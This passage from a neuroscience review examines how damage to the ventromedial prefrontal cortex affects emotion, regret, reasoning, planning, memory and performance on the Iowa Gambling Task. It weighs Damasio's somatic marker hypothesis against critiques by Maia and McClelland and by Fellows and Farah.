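Disappointment is the difference between the chosen gamble's result and its other possible result. Regret is the difference between the results of the chosen and rejected gambles. Because surprising results affect people more, the researchers multiplied each difference by one minus the probability of what happened. For regret, that probability is the chance that both gambles would turn out as they did.

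Suppose a player wins $8 on a gamble that had a 50% chance of paying that amount, then sees that the rejected gamble paid $32, which had a 20% chance. The regret term is (8 − 32) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or −21.6. For healthy people, *c* was 0.14, so seeing the missed $32 lowered their rating by about three points. For the vmPFC patients, *c* was 0.15, so the drop was practically the same. For people with lateral orbital damage, *c* was only 0.05, and the drop was about one point.

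The vmPFC patients also reacted more strongly than healthy people to the money itself. Each dollar won or lost moved a healthy person's rating by 0.47 points and a vmPFC patient's by 0.71. Yet when one gamble offered both a higher average return and less risk, the vmPFC patients chose it only 48% of the time, against 77% for healthy people. Their average IQ was 101, so low intelligence doesn't explain their choices. People with lateral orbital damage, by contrast, felt little regret but chose about as well as healthy people.

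Levens and colleagues had predicted weak regret in both groups. To explain the conflict with the 2004 experiment, they propose that the earlier patients also had lateral orbital damage, which would have weakened their regret. They could not check this because Camille and colleagues had published a map only of the area where most of the lesions overlapped. Schneider and Koenigs are more definite, writing that the 2004 lesions did extend into the lateral orbital cortex and that the 2013 vmPFC group's did not. But Levens and colleagues say they can't rule out some overlap between their groups.

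The lateral orbital explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on six patients, and Levens and colleagues describe the difference in regret between them and the seven vmPFC patients as only a trend. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower claim that people with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain can make poor choices and still feel worse when they see what they have missed.

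### Depression and stress in veterans

Koenigs and colleagues studied American veterans of the Vietnam War, some of whom had survived penetrating head wounds. In papers from 2007 and 2008, which Schneider and Koenigs review, veterans with vmPFC damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than both veterans with damage elsewhere in the brain and those with no brain damage. Wartime wounds have an advantage for research because they depend less on the victim's character than many civilian head injuries do. But the groups were small, and only seven veterans in the 2008 study had vmPFC damage on both sides.

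Of the symptoms of depression, veterans with vmPFC damage reported as much fatigue, poor sleep and change in appetite as anyone else, but much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness. They may have felt these emotions less, or they may have spent less time judging themselves, which guilt and worthlessness both involve. Koenigs's proposal that vmPFC damage reduces insight into one's own emotional state would fit the second explanation.

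Surgeons have deliberately destroyed parts of the vmPFC, or the white matter beneath it, to relieve severe depression that had not responded to other treatments. Schneider and Koenigs report that negative emotion fell markedly in some of these patients.

Other groups with vmPFC damage do not seem unusually cheerful. The seven patients in the regret experiment averaged 9 on a standard depression questionnaire, about the same as the comparison patients' 8. Gillihan's patients had more negative emotion than other people. These results may be compatible with the veterans' data. Average scores in people who are not depressed have little room to fall, whereas combat veterans have a high risk of illness that an injury might protect them from. General negative emotion also includes anger and irritation, and someone can have plenty of both without feeling guilty or worthless.

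### Amygdala activity and waiting for bad pictures

According to an influential model of mood and anxiety disorders, the vmPFC restrains the amygdala, so when the vmPFC is underactive, the amygdala responds too strongly and negative emotion rises. Motzkin, Philippi and colleagues tested this in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for the Regulation of Amygdala Activity*. They showed unpleasant and neutral pictures to four people who had lost much of the vmPFC on both sides, and to 19 healthy people, in a brain scanner. As the model predicts, the patients' amygdalas responded more strongly to the unpleasant pictures than those of the healthy participants.

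On this model, the patients should have been gloomier or more anxious than healthy people. Their average scores for depression, anxiety and negative emotion were slightly higher, but not significantly, and a study of four patients could easily miss a real difference. The veterans' low rates of depression and PTSD are harder to reconcile with the model. Myers-Schulz and Koenigs argued in 2012 that the model is too simple because different parts of the vmPFC have different roles in emotion. Amygdala activity, like a sweating palm, is also not itself a feeling. The scans show that one part of the brain involved in emotion was still working and was perhaps overactive.

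*Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Lesions Alter Neural and Physiological Correlates of Anticipation* (Motzkin, Philippi and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of anticipation from the same experiment. A symbol appeared a few seconds before each picture. An X meant the picture would be unpleasant, an O meant it would be neutral, and a question mark meant it could be either. In healthy people the insula, which tracks the state of the body, responded most to the question mark. In the patients its response differed mainly between X and O. Their brains therefore still registered that something unpleasant was coming, but did not show the usual response to uncertainty.

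The patients' heart rates also varied less than those of healthy people, both during the task and while lying at rest, so the difference can't be specific to waiting for a bad picture.

### Weaker guilt, stronger anger

These studies broadly fit the pattern Schneider and Koenigs describe, of weaker guilt and embarrassment and stronger anger. The weakened emotions mostly involve thinking about oneself or other people, as does the feeling of worthlessness, which the veterans seldom reported. People with vmPFC damage are also more likely to reject unfair offers of money, which may be another sign of poorly controlled anger.

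This is a group tendency, and many patients don't follow it. In Hornak's study, anger was among the emotions that most often increased and also among those that most often decreased. Manohar and Husain (2016), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, found similar variety in responses to reward. They selected 19 people with damage limited to the lower and inner prefrontal cortex from a database of 453 people who had had a bleed around the brain. A sound at the start of each trial indicated how large a reward the patient could win by moving their eyes quickly. On average, the prospect of a larger reward sped up the patients' eye movements and widened their pupils less than it did in healthy people, but some patients responded abnormally strongly.

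If Bechara and Damasio's 2005 proposal about present and imagined triggers is right, vmPFC damage should weaken patients' dread of losing money but not their distress when they lose it. Much of the evidence fits. Patients have normal SCRs to a loud noise but weak ones while they wait for a startling sound. In the regret experiment, they reacted strongly to losses but still chose gambles that were likely to lose. Levens and colleagues suggest that people who anticipate results badly find them more surprising and so more upsetting. Jenkins and colleagues also cite reports of exaggerated reactions to things immediately in front of the patient.

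But the patients had weak SCRs to the pictures in the 1990 experiment and to the music in the later one, even though both were present. A defender of the proposal could reasonably reply that a photograph of a disaster moves people only when they think about what it depicts, so it counts as a thought rather than a present event. However, this reply would also let a defender reclassify almost any conflicting result, because most things that move adults do so partly through what they mean. The difference between present and expected events is clearest for simple stimuli such as noises, and much less clear for events that ruin a person's life.

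### Whether patients can report their own feelings

Most of the evidence about what these patients feel comes from their own reports, which may be unreliable because poor insight is one of the most common results of their injuries. In Barrash's study, relatives reported a lack of insight more often in people with vmPFC damage than in those with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. Hornak's patients also had to compare their present emotions with those they remembered from before an operation one to 22 years earlier, and vmPFC damage can itself distort memory.

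Still, among the 23 patients in Hornak's study who had damage on one side and completed the emotion questions, those with lesions in the key area of the cingulate and the cortex above it reported far more emotional change than the rest. The patients could not have known which answer their lesion predicted. If poor insight had made their reports worthless, their scores should not have differed so much by lesion site.

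A person who doesn't notice her own anger will tend to say that she isn't angry. Poor insight can therefore explain why patients report too little emotion, but it doesn't explain well why some say that they cry more, enjoy music more or feel worse after a sad film. The reports most open to doubt are those of missing emotion, including the veterans' low scores for guilt and sadness and perhaps Elliot's remark about his own lost feelings.

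People's ratings of how they feel at a given moment are easier to trust than their descriptions of their own personalities. A player who has just lost $32 needs little self-knowledge or memory to say that she is unhappy. The studies by Gillihan, Levens and Jenkins used such ratings and found normal or stronger than normal feelings in people with vmPFC damage. Camille's experiment also used them but found weak regret and weak SCRs. Self-report therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, and the exact location of the damage may matter more.

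Relatives remember what the patient was like before the injury, but they have to infer what he feels now from his expression and behaviour, as a wife does when she rates her husband's emotional experience as blunted. In the film experiment, people with orbital damage reported ordinary feelings while strangers saw less pleasure on their faces. If the same happens at home, a family may mistake a still face for a lack of feeling.

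## Tests of reasoning and planning

People with vmPFC damage usually keep much of their emotion. They tend to reason well when an examiner sets a short problem with clear limits, but badly when they have to organise several jobs for themselves. Writers who blame the patients' ruined lives on damaged emotion usually cite the good scores on the short problems, because these seem to rule out any other cause.

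### Elliot's test scores

Before Elliot met Damasio, doctors elsewhere had blamed his failures on emotional and psychological problems and sent him for psychotherapy, which didn't help. Damasio expected Elliot to pass ordinary intelligence tests but fail the few that are sensitive to frontal damage.

Elliot's subtest scores on the standard adult intelligence scale were all average or superior. In a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, he had to remember three consonants while counting backwards for up to 18 seconds. Most people with frontal damage do badly at this, but he got every answer right. He scored 95% on a similar test in which he did calculations for 15 seconds before recalling the items. He also passed a card-sorting test, completing six categories in 70 cards.

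Elliot also did normally on estimation questions, which Tim Shallice and M. Evans had designed so that hardly anyone would know the answers. To estimate how many elephants live in Iowa, for example, a person has to realise that they would be in zoos and wildlife parks, guess how many of these the state has, and then guess how many elephants each one keeps.

Elliot's memory, attention and logic worked well, but his scores are weaker evidence about the vmPFC than Damasio's surprise suggests. Schneider and Koenigs describe a study of 344 people with brain damage that included several tests of executive abilities such as planning and switching between rules. Poor scores were associated with damage to the anterior cingulate and to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, so someone with a badly damaged vmPFC could do well on these tests.

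### Social and moral problems

Damasio next checked whether Elliot still knew how people ought to behave. He and Eslinger asked, for example, whether Elliot would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught. Elliot answered as the laboratory staff would have.

Saver and Damasio (1991) then reported a more systematic study in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*. Damasio describes its five tests in his book.

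| Ability tested | Example | Elliot's result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of options | Someone has broken a spouse's flower pot. What could they do to keep the spouse from getting angry? | As many relevant solutions as the comparison group |
| Considering consequences | A bank teller hands a customer too much money. What does the customer think, and what happens next? | Better than the comparison group |
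| Finding the means to a social goal | A newcomer ends up with many good friends in the neighbourhood. How did this come about? | "Impeccable", in Damasio's judgement |
| Predicting outcomes | A cartoon shows people in some situation. Which of three other cartoons shows the likeliest result? | Normal |
| Moral reasoning | Should a man steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why? | Between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale |

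The moral scale runs from obeying rules to avoid punishment (stage 1) to reasoning about rights and the social contract (stage 5). By age 36, about 89% of middle-class American men reason at stage 3 or 4 and 11% at stage 5, so Elliot's result was excellent.

At the end of one session, Elliot had produced plenty of workable options. He smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

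For Damasio, the remark illustrates the difference between listing options and choosing one. Of the five tests, only the moral one asked Elliot to decide what someone should do. In real life, other people also respond to each action, and their responses create new problems. *Descartes' Error* therefore places Elliot's defect late in reasoning, at or near the point of choice.

A description of EVR, who is almost certainly the same man, fits this well because he kept reasoning without reaching a decision. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) reports that EVR could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing each restaurant's seating plan, menu and management. He would drive to each one to see how busy it was and still not choose.

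Elliot's scores alone cannot show that vmPFC damage always spares social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports a test of interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. The 20 people with vmPFC damage did worse than 23 healthy people, while nine people with dorsolateral damage did not. Elliot could have had the same difficulty without it affecting his scores, because Saver presented the problems almost entirely in words. In daily life, he would have to recognize that his wife was angry before he could use what he knew about calming her.

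### Errands, budgets and other open-ended tasks

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess described three people with head injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. The researchers then gave them shopping errands, which included buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard. One of the rules was to spend as little money as possible. In another test, the patients had to divide their time between six tasks.

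Each task was fairly simple, but all three patients had severe difficulty and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Elliot did the same at work when he spent a day reading one document. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this kind of problem because, as *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains, they seldom require anyone to plan for more than a few minutes or manage competing tasks.

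The three patients' injuries extended beyond the vmPFC. To find out whether vmPFC damage in particular mattered, Tranel, Hathaway-Nepple and Anderson gave an adapted errands test to nine people with vmPFC damage on both sides, as reported in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. These patients made more errors and completed fewer errands than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers concluded that managing everyday tasks depends on the vmPFC. They also cautioned that the tests take a lot of time and may add too little to standard executive tests to justify routine clinical use.

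Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations in their three patients. They argued instead that the patients formed an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something around them prompted it.

The case of LG, a 56-year-old man with vmPFC damage from a burst aneurysm, fits this proposal. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes how a researcher asked him to find his way from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He set off correctly but then turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he got there, he could say where he should have been. He managed the journey when he was frequently reminded of his destination. Since the reminders gave him a goal rather than a feeling, his main difficulty seems to have been keeping the goal in mind.

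Schneider and Koenigs summarise three other studies of open-ended problems. Goel and colleagues (1997) set a financial planning task, and patients had trouble finding workable solutions and carrying out a plan to save money. Fellows (2006) had people search for an apartment, and those with vmPFC damage did worse than healthy people, though they took longer. Peters and colleagues (2017) asked people what to do about an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay, and the patients thought of fewer valid options than the comparison groups.

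These patients had trouble thinking of options, which Elliot found easy. Either he was better at it than most, or Saver's problems were less demanding than Peters's. In any case, Elliot's results don't justify the general claim that vmPFC damage affects only the final choice.

The apartment result may reflect a poorly organised search more than poor judgement of apartments. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that people with vmPFC damage weigh the features of houses much as other people do, though they weigh the features of artworks differently.

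### Logic with emotional content

In logic puzzles, researchers can change an argument's emotional content while keeping its form the same. Goel, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Lesions to Polar/Orbital Prefrontal Cortex Selectively Impair Reasoning about Emotional Material*, gave 40 three-line arguments to three groups of Vietnam veterans. Seventeen had wounds on one side of the brain, mainly at the front tip and underside of the frontal lobe, an area that overlaps with the vmPFC. Another 24 had damage towards the back of the brain, mostly in the parietal lobes, and 22 had no head injury. All three groups judged whether each conclusion followed from the first two lines, regardless of whether it was true.

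A neutral argument was:

- Some apples are sweet fruit.
- All sweet fruit are grapes.
- Some grapes are apples.

An emotional one was:

- All Americans are brave people.
- No brave people are Vietnam veterans.
- No Vietnam veterans are Americans.

Both conclusions are false, but both follow logically. To answer correctly, people must set aside what they know, and most find this hard. Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

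The frontal patients did about as well as the healthy veterans on neutral arguments (73% right against 74%) but worse on emotional ones, where they got 62% right, compared with 77% for the healthy veterans and 78% for the parietal patients. Almost all of this gap came from emotional arguments in which belief and logic conflicted. The frontal patients got 42% of these right, which is worse than guessing, while the healthy veterans got 70%.

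The frontal patients found the conclusions no more believable than the other groups did, and their ratings of how emotional the arguments were did not differ significantly. Goel and colleagues suggest that this part of the brain normally filters out emotional content before a person evaluates the logic, and that after damage the emotion gets through and disrupts reasoning. If they are right, these patients reason badly because of emotion they still have. However, the ratings used only four categories, so they could easily have missed differences in how strongly the patients reacted.

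Eimontaite, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential roles of polar orbital prefrontal cortex and parietal lobes*, tested 92 veterans with damage in various parts of the brain on a different kind of argument. A neutral example had the premises "Either there exist pink elephants or white mice, but not both" and "There are no white mice", and the conclusion "There are pink elephants". A statistical search linked poor performance on emotional arguments to damage in the same frontal area. The 16 patients with damage there got 58% of these arguments right, against 79% for healthy veterans.

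But on neutral arguments in which belief and logic conflicted, the same patients did much better than healthy veterans, getting 67% right against 38%. A broken emotional filter can't explain this. Eimontaite and colleagues propose instead that the damage weakens the influence of belief, which helps on neutral arguments like these, but also removes the extra care that people normally take with unpleasant material. Healthy veterans' scores on conflicting arguments did rise from 38% to 72% when the content was unpleasant.

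This explanation is closer to Damasio's view, since the patients lack a useful effect of emotion. But each veteran judged only eight arguments of this kind, four emotional and four neutral. The researchers also defined the frontal group by finding where damage was associated with low scores on emotional arguments, which exaggerates the group's deficit on those arguments. This method doesn't exaggerate the group's advantage on neutral arguments. Both studies recruited from the same register of veterans, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

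Goel, Marling and colleagues (2019) report in *Patients with lesions to left prefrontal cortex (BA 9 and BA 10)* that people with damage to these areas hold less entrenched beliefs and are more sceptical reasoners. This fits with belief having less influence on their reasoning, though the areas only partly match those in the earlier studies.

### Memory and imagining the future

Greene and Haidt (2002) attribute these patients' disastrous judgement to emotional deficits that leave them "unable to feel their way through life". This explanation is attractive if the patients' other mental abilities are intact, but the planning tests already make that doubtful, and vmPFC damage also affects memory and imagination.

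Damage to the vmPFC can affect memory in ways that standard tests don't detect. The patients with vmPFC damage in *Present and future self in memory* had normal scores for abstract reasoning, attention, short-term memory and recalling a story, but they did badly at recognising items that they had earlier considered in relation to themselves. Their average accuracy score was 0.11, against 0.48 for healthy people and 0.25 for people with damage elsewhere. Both other groups remembered items better when they had related them to themselves rather than to someone else, but the vmPFC patients did not.

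Some patients' false memories could also lead to bad decisions. A man who misremembers how a business partner treated him may trust the wrong person, even if his feelings are normal.

Patients with vmPFC damage also have trouble imagining the future. Schneider and Koenigs describe a 2005 study in which Fellows and Farah asked people to think of events in their future lives. Those with vmPFC damage thought of events closer to the present than the comparison groups did. In later studies by Bertossi and colleagues, such patients were less able to imagine future and fictional scenes.

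These findings make it more plausible that poor foresight causes both the emotional changes and the bad decisions. If so, restoring a patient's capacity for dread would not help much, because the patient would still foresee few things to dread.

Patients may also have trouble ranking what is relevant. EVR treated a restaurant's seating plan as worth hours of thought, and Elliot could spend an afternoon choosing how to sort papers. This is harder to classify as a cognitive problem. Damasio would say that feelings make some facts matter more than others, so his theory predicts poor ranking in these patients. A critic would say that a person can judge relevance by remembering the purpose of the task, and the anecdotes fit both views.

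Elliot's test results are a problem for the rival explanation, that his failures were cognitive. He did better than the comparison group at considering consequences, and his scores on memory tests were normal. A cognitive explanation would have to involve a deficit that these tests did not measure, such as trouble keeping a goal in mind for a whole day.

Anderson, Barrash and colleagues (2006) argue in *Impairments of emotion and real-world complex behavior following childhood- or adult-onset damage* that clinicians have paid too little attention to emotion, and that closer attention to emotional problems could improve the assessment and rehabilitation of people with vmPFC damage. This is reasonable advice even if emotion is only one of several causes of these patients' difficulties.

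To show that lost feeling alone makes patients run their lives badly, researchers would need to compare patients who match in planning, memory and imagination but differ in emotion, and find that those with weaker emotion do worse. The woman who used a written daily list managed far better but stayed irritable, which suggests that cognitive problems matter a good deal.

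## The gambling task and the body-signal theory

Damasio thinks his patients make bad decisions because they can still think of an option but no longer get the bodily warning that used to come with it. He calls these warnings *somatic markers*, from the Greek word for body, and his theory the somatic marker hypothesis. The best-known evidence for it comes from a card game that he and his colleagues at the University of Iowa published in 1994. People with vmPFC damage usually play this game badly, and researchers still disagree about why.

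### How a somatic marker works

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes the process in detail. Suppose the woman with the missed mortgage payments thinks of borrowing from her brother, whose last loan to her ended in a bitter quarrel. On Damasio's account:

1. The thought of asking him brings back related facts as mental images, such as how much he lent her and what he said when she was late paying it back.
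2. At about the same time, her vmPFC reactivates the emotion that went with those events. It stores neither the facts nor the emotion, only a link between that kind of situation and that kind of emotion, and it works through the amygdala and other regions that control the body.
3. Her stomach tightens, and the change registers in the insula and other cortex that represents the body. Damasio calls this route the "body loop". In the "as if body loop", the vmPFC signals this cortex directly. The cortex takes on the pattern it would have had if her stomach had tightened, though her body has not changed.
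4. This pattern occurs together with the image of asking her brother, and so marks that option as bad.
5. The marker affects her decision. If she is conscious of it, it works as an alarm (or as an incentive, when the marker is positive). If she isn't, it can still bias her thinking, for example by changing the release of the chemical messenger dopamine. Markers also strengthen attention and working memory.

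The woman drops the idea quickly and spends her time on selling the car or ringing the bank. In this theory, emotion rules out some options early, leaving few enough to compare by reasoning about their advantages and disadvantages.

Someone without markers has to compare every option by logic alone, which is slow, and the options all look about equally good. Damasio sees this in his patients, and it fits the afternoons Elliot spent deciding how to sort papers. But Damasio also calls random and impulsive choice a "related pattern". The theory therefore covers both a man who cannot choose a restaurant and one who rushes into a bad business deal, which makes it hard to refute from behaviour alone.

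Losing one's markers would be a much smaller loss than losing one's emotions. Damasio thinks many daily decisions involve a marker but no feeling, because the person doesn't attend to the bodily change. He also holds that a startling noise acts on the body through a simpler network that bypasses the cortex, which would explain his patients' normal sweat responses to loud noises. The damage impairs patients in situations with an emotional history, especially personal and social ones.

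Damasio reached the body-signal theory by elimination. Because his patients' test scores were normal, he took their altered emotion to be an important part of the problem. The later work on planning, memory and imagination suggests that he ruled out too much. The card game was meant to test the theory more directly.

### The four decks

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and tries to make as much profit as possible from four identical-looking decks of cards. She turns over one card at a time and can switch decks whenever she likes. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, but the experimenter doesn't tell her that.

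| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty in ten cards | Average result per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five | $1,250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | One | $1,250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | Five | $250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | One | $250 | +$25 |

The average result per card is the win minus the average penalty. For deck B it is 100 − (0.1 × 1,250) = −25, and for deck D it is 50 − (0.1 × 250) = +25. A player who drew all 100 cards from A and B would lose about $2,500, more than the loan. One who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500, and one who chose at random would roughly break even. The decks with the larger wins therefore lose money overall, and the player has to learn this from experience.

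Damasio argues that nobody can work out which decks are risky by calculation. His team asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not give the net gain or loss for each deck. He concludes that players must "sense" which decks are risky. That conclusion goes too far, because a player can know that deck B is a bad bet without being able to say how much it loses.

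### Choices, and sweating before a choice

The 1994 experiment compared six people with vmPFC damage to 44 healthy people. As Damasio recounts, the healthy players sampled all four decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and kept to them from about halfway through. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did the same. Those with vmPFC damage kept choosing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Damasio presents the game as the first laboratory test to detect these patients' everyday problem, although Shallice and Burgess's shopping errands had revealed a similar problem three years earlier in people with wider injuries.

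The Iowa team considered three explanations: the patients might be so attracted to large wins that later penalties counted for little, they might be indifferent to penalties, or they might be insensitive to any future consequence, good or bad. To test these, the researchers changed the game so that the penalties came up front and the rewards were unpredictable. The patients went on behaving as before. Damasio takes this as evidence against the first two explanations and prefers the third.

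In 1996 the team recorded skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to sweat in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. They had no comparable responses before taking a card from a good deck. The patients with vmPFC damage had no such warning responses, but their skin responses were normal when they lost money.

The patients' bodies therefore reacted to losing money but not to the risk of losing it. This fits Bechara and Damasio's later proposal about imagined and present triggers, but it does not fit a description of these patients as emotionless. *The role of emotion in decision-making (2004)*, a review that supports the hypothesis, describes them more accurately as people who "can no longer process emotional information normally".

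Amygdala damage seems to remove more of the emotional response than vmPFC damage does. In 1999 the Iowa team compared patients with each kind of damage as they won or lost money. According to *Measures of skin conductance and heart rate in alcoholic men and women*, which summarises the study, patients with vmPFC damage had skin responses to both wins and losses, while patients with amygdala damage had them to neither. This is roughly what Damasio's theory predicts, since it gives the amygdala a part in both primary and secondary emotions.

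### What the patients knew

In an experiment published in 1997, the Iowa team interrupted the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask the players what they knew and how they felt about it. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) report in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that, on average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. Before the hunch, they had begun to prefer the good decks and to sweat when about to choose from the bad ones. Some healthy players never worked out the game and still played well.

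Several of the patients with vmPFC damage could tell the researchers which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them, without the warning sweat. Bechara and colleagues conclude that people can choose well without conscious knowledge of the situation, and that conscious knowledge alone does not make them choose well.

The claim that knowledge is unnecessary rests on results from healthy players early in the game, while the claim that it is insufficient rests on results from the patients. The second claim matters more for the question of what damaged emotion does to reason, because it concerns people who had reached the right conclusion and did not act on it.

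### What healthy players know

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they told the Iowa team. People asked a broad question such as "Tell me all you know" often leave out what they are unsure of.

Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University played the game. Half answered the original Iowa questions, and half answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points. It asked them to rate each deck, to name the one they would pick if they had to keep to it, and to estimate its average win, the number of losing cards in ten and the average loss. From the last three answers the researchers worked out what each student ought to expect from a deck:

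expected result = average win − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Early in the game the $100 decks are ahead because their heavy penalties have not yet come up, so a sensible player would prefer those decks. The researchers therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that student so far.

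The students who heard the original questions gave much the same results as the Iowa players. Those who filled in the questionnaire showed that they knew far more. From the first set of questions, after card 20, most of them identified one of their two best decks on every measure. Nearly all the students who were choosing well could give figures that justified their choice. One gave figures that did not, but she had a sound reason in words. Overall, the students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

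Maia and McClelland claim only that the game gives no reason to believe in unconscious markers, because players had conscious knowledge at least as early as they played well. They do not claim to have disproved such markers, since a student may be able to explain a choice that she made for some other reason. They tested no patients and did not measure sweating.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the Iowa players' warning sweat began when Maia and McClelland's students had only minimal knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2005) rechecked their data and found that by card 50, at least 80% of the students knew on every measure that the $50 decks were good. The Iowa players' hunches began at about that card, and the difference in their sweating before it was not statistically significant. The healthy players may therefore have sweated because they knew that a deck was dangerous. The evidence from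 healthy players favors Maia and McClelland.

It is also unclear what the sweat responds to. The bad decks lose money overall and also have larger swings. Single-card results have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $375 for deck B, against $75 for deck D. Maia and McClelland describe how Tomb and colleagues (2002) altered the game so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. The Iowa team suggested that the sweat in this version reflected a positive marker. That is possible, since skin conductance can't distinguish dread from excitement. But a marker has to indicate to the brain whether an option is good or bad, and Maia and McClelland point out that the Iowa team had not found any bodily signal that does.

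The Iowa team's main reply was that the critics had attacked a claim the theory does not make. Bechara and colleagues write that the theory concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not whether the player is conscious of the facts. They also deny that the theory was ever based on the game, saying they developed it to explain patients whose intellect was intact but whose emotions were impaired. They ask a good question: if sweating comes from knowing which decks are bad, why did the patients who knew this not sweat?

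Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer in their first paper. The lesion might cut both the path from knowledge to behaviour and the path from knowledge to the sweat glands. The missing signal and the bad choices would then be separate effects of the same damage, a possibility that Elliot's history also left open. The 1996 and 1997 experiments cannot rule this out, because each found the two problems in the same people.

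### The order of the cards

The arrangement of the decks suggests a different explanation. A player who draws from deck B wins $100 nine times in a row before losing $1,250, so she learns to like the deck and then has to unlearn that preference. Psychologists call changing a learned response when the rewards change *reversal learning*, and people with vmPFC damage are bad at it.

Rolls and colleagues demonstrated this in 1994 with a much simpler game, which Maia and McClelland describe. Two patterns appeared on a touch screen, one at a time. Patients won a point for touching one pattern or leaving the other alone, and lost a point for a wrong response. Then the researchers swapped which pattern to touch. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could report that the rules had changed, but they didn't change their responses. Fellows and Farah later found the same difficulty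 in people whose damage was limited to the vmPFC. In both studies, the patients who were worst at adjusting to the swap also had the most trouble in daily life.

*Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (Fellows and Farah, 2005) tested whether poor reversal learning explains the low scores on the Iowa gambling task. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards within each deck so that the $100 decks no longer began with a run of wins, and changed nothing else. People with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah conclude that poor reversal learning largely explains why these patients do badly on the original version.

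This result is the strongest evidence against the somatic marker hypothesis as an explanation of how people play the game. The reordered decks still look identical, pay the same amounts and carry unpredictable penalties, so a player with no markers should find them as hard as the originals, as Maia and McClelland observe. The result is also evidence against the idea that the patients ignore the future. The penalty comes with the card, so even someone who cares only about the next few seconds has a reason to avoid deck B once they have learned how it behaves.

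Bechara and colleagues answer the general point about reversal but do not discuss the reordered decks. They argue that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal, a somatic marker, to abandon a response that used to be rewarded. They add that some people with vmPFC damage have no trouble with simple reversal tasks but may still fail the Iowa game. Many do excellently on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also requires players to drop a rule that used to work. The patients also leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but they return to it sooner and more often.

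Maia and McClelland dispute most of this. They reply that switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape is a different skill from reversal and depends on the outer part of the prefrontal cortex. They also cite Rolls's argument that the vmPFC has direct connections to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal. Sending the signal out through the body and reading it back would be slow and noisy when a direct route exists. This is a good argument against the body loop but a weaker one against the as-if loop, which doesn't involve the body.

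If the stop signal is a marker, a narrower version of the hypothesis could still be true. Markers would help people give up an old preference but would not be needed each time someone weighs an uncertain option. Maia and McClelland accept that the evidence does not rule this out.

The reversal account also suggests that the patients' failure need not come from a lack of emotion. A patient who keeps going back to a deck that used to pay well is not indifferent to it, and may still be attracted to it because of the earlier wins. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Stout and colleagues in which the patients' choices followed the most recent result instead of the whole run of results. This pattern also fits someone who reacts to wins and losses but is poor at using earlier results to guide later choices. Whether that is a fault of emotion, learning or both depends on how one distinguishes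 them.

### Which damage matters

People with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also do badly at the game, and both sides of the dispute cite *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002) on this point. The study compared patients with orbital, dorsolateral, dorsomedial (upper inner) and large frontal lesions on the Iowa game and two newer tasks. Fellows and Farah also found that dorsolateral patients did badly, but poor reversal learning did not explain these patients' scores. Bechara and colleagues accept that such patients fail and attribute it to poor working memory. A low score alone is therefore not enough to establish whether a player's trouble is emotional.

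The largest study, Glascher et al. (2012), separates the two kinds of failure fairly well. It tested 344 people, 165 of them with frontal damage, and for each small block of brain tissue compared the scores of people with and without damage there. It linked poor scores on executive tests to damage in the dorsolateral and anterior cingulate cortex. Schneider and Koenigs report that poor play in the Iowa game, mapped in the same way, was most strongly associated with damage to the vmPFC.

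This kind of map avoids a weakness of the early Iowa experiments, in which researchers studied a few people who had both the lesion and severe problems in everyday life. But it shows only where the damage matters, not how, so it would look the same if vmPFC damage harmed only reversal learning.

The finding has also held up in smaller groups. Schneider and Koenigs cite studies from 2015 and 2016 that again found that people with vmPFC damage play poorly, and two others that found the deficit was stable over time. So the dispute is no longer about whether these patients do badly in the original game.

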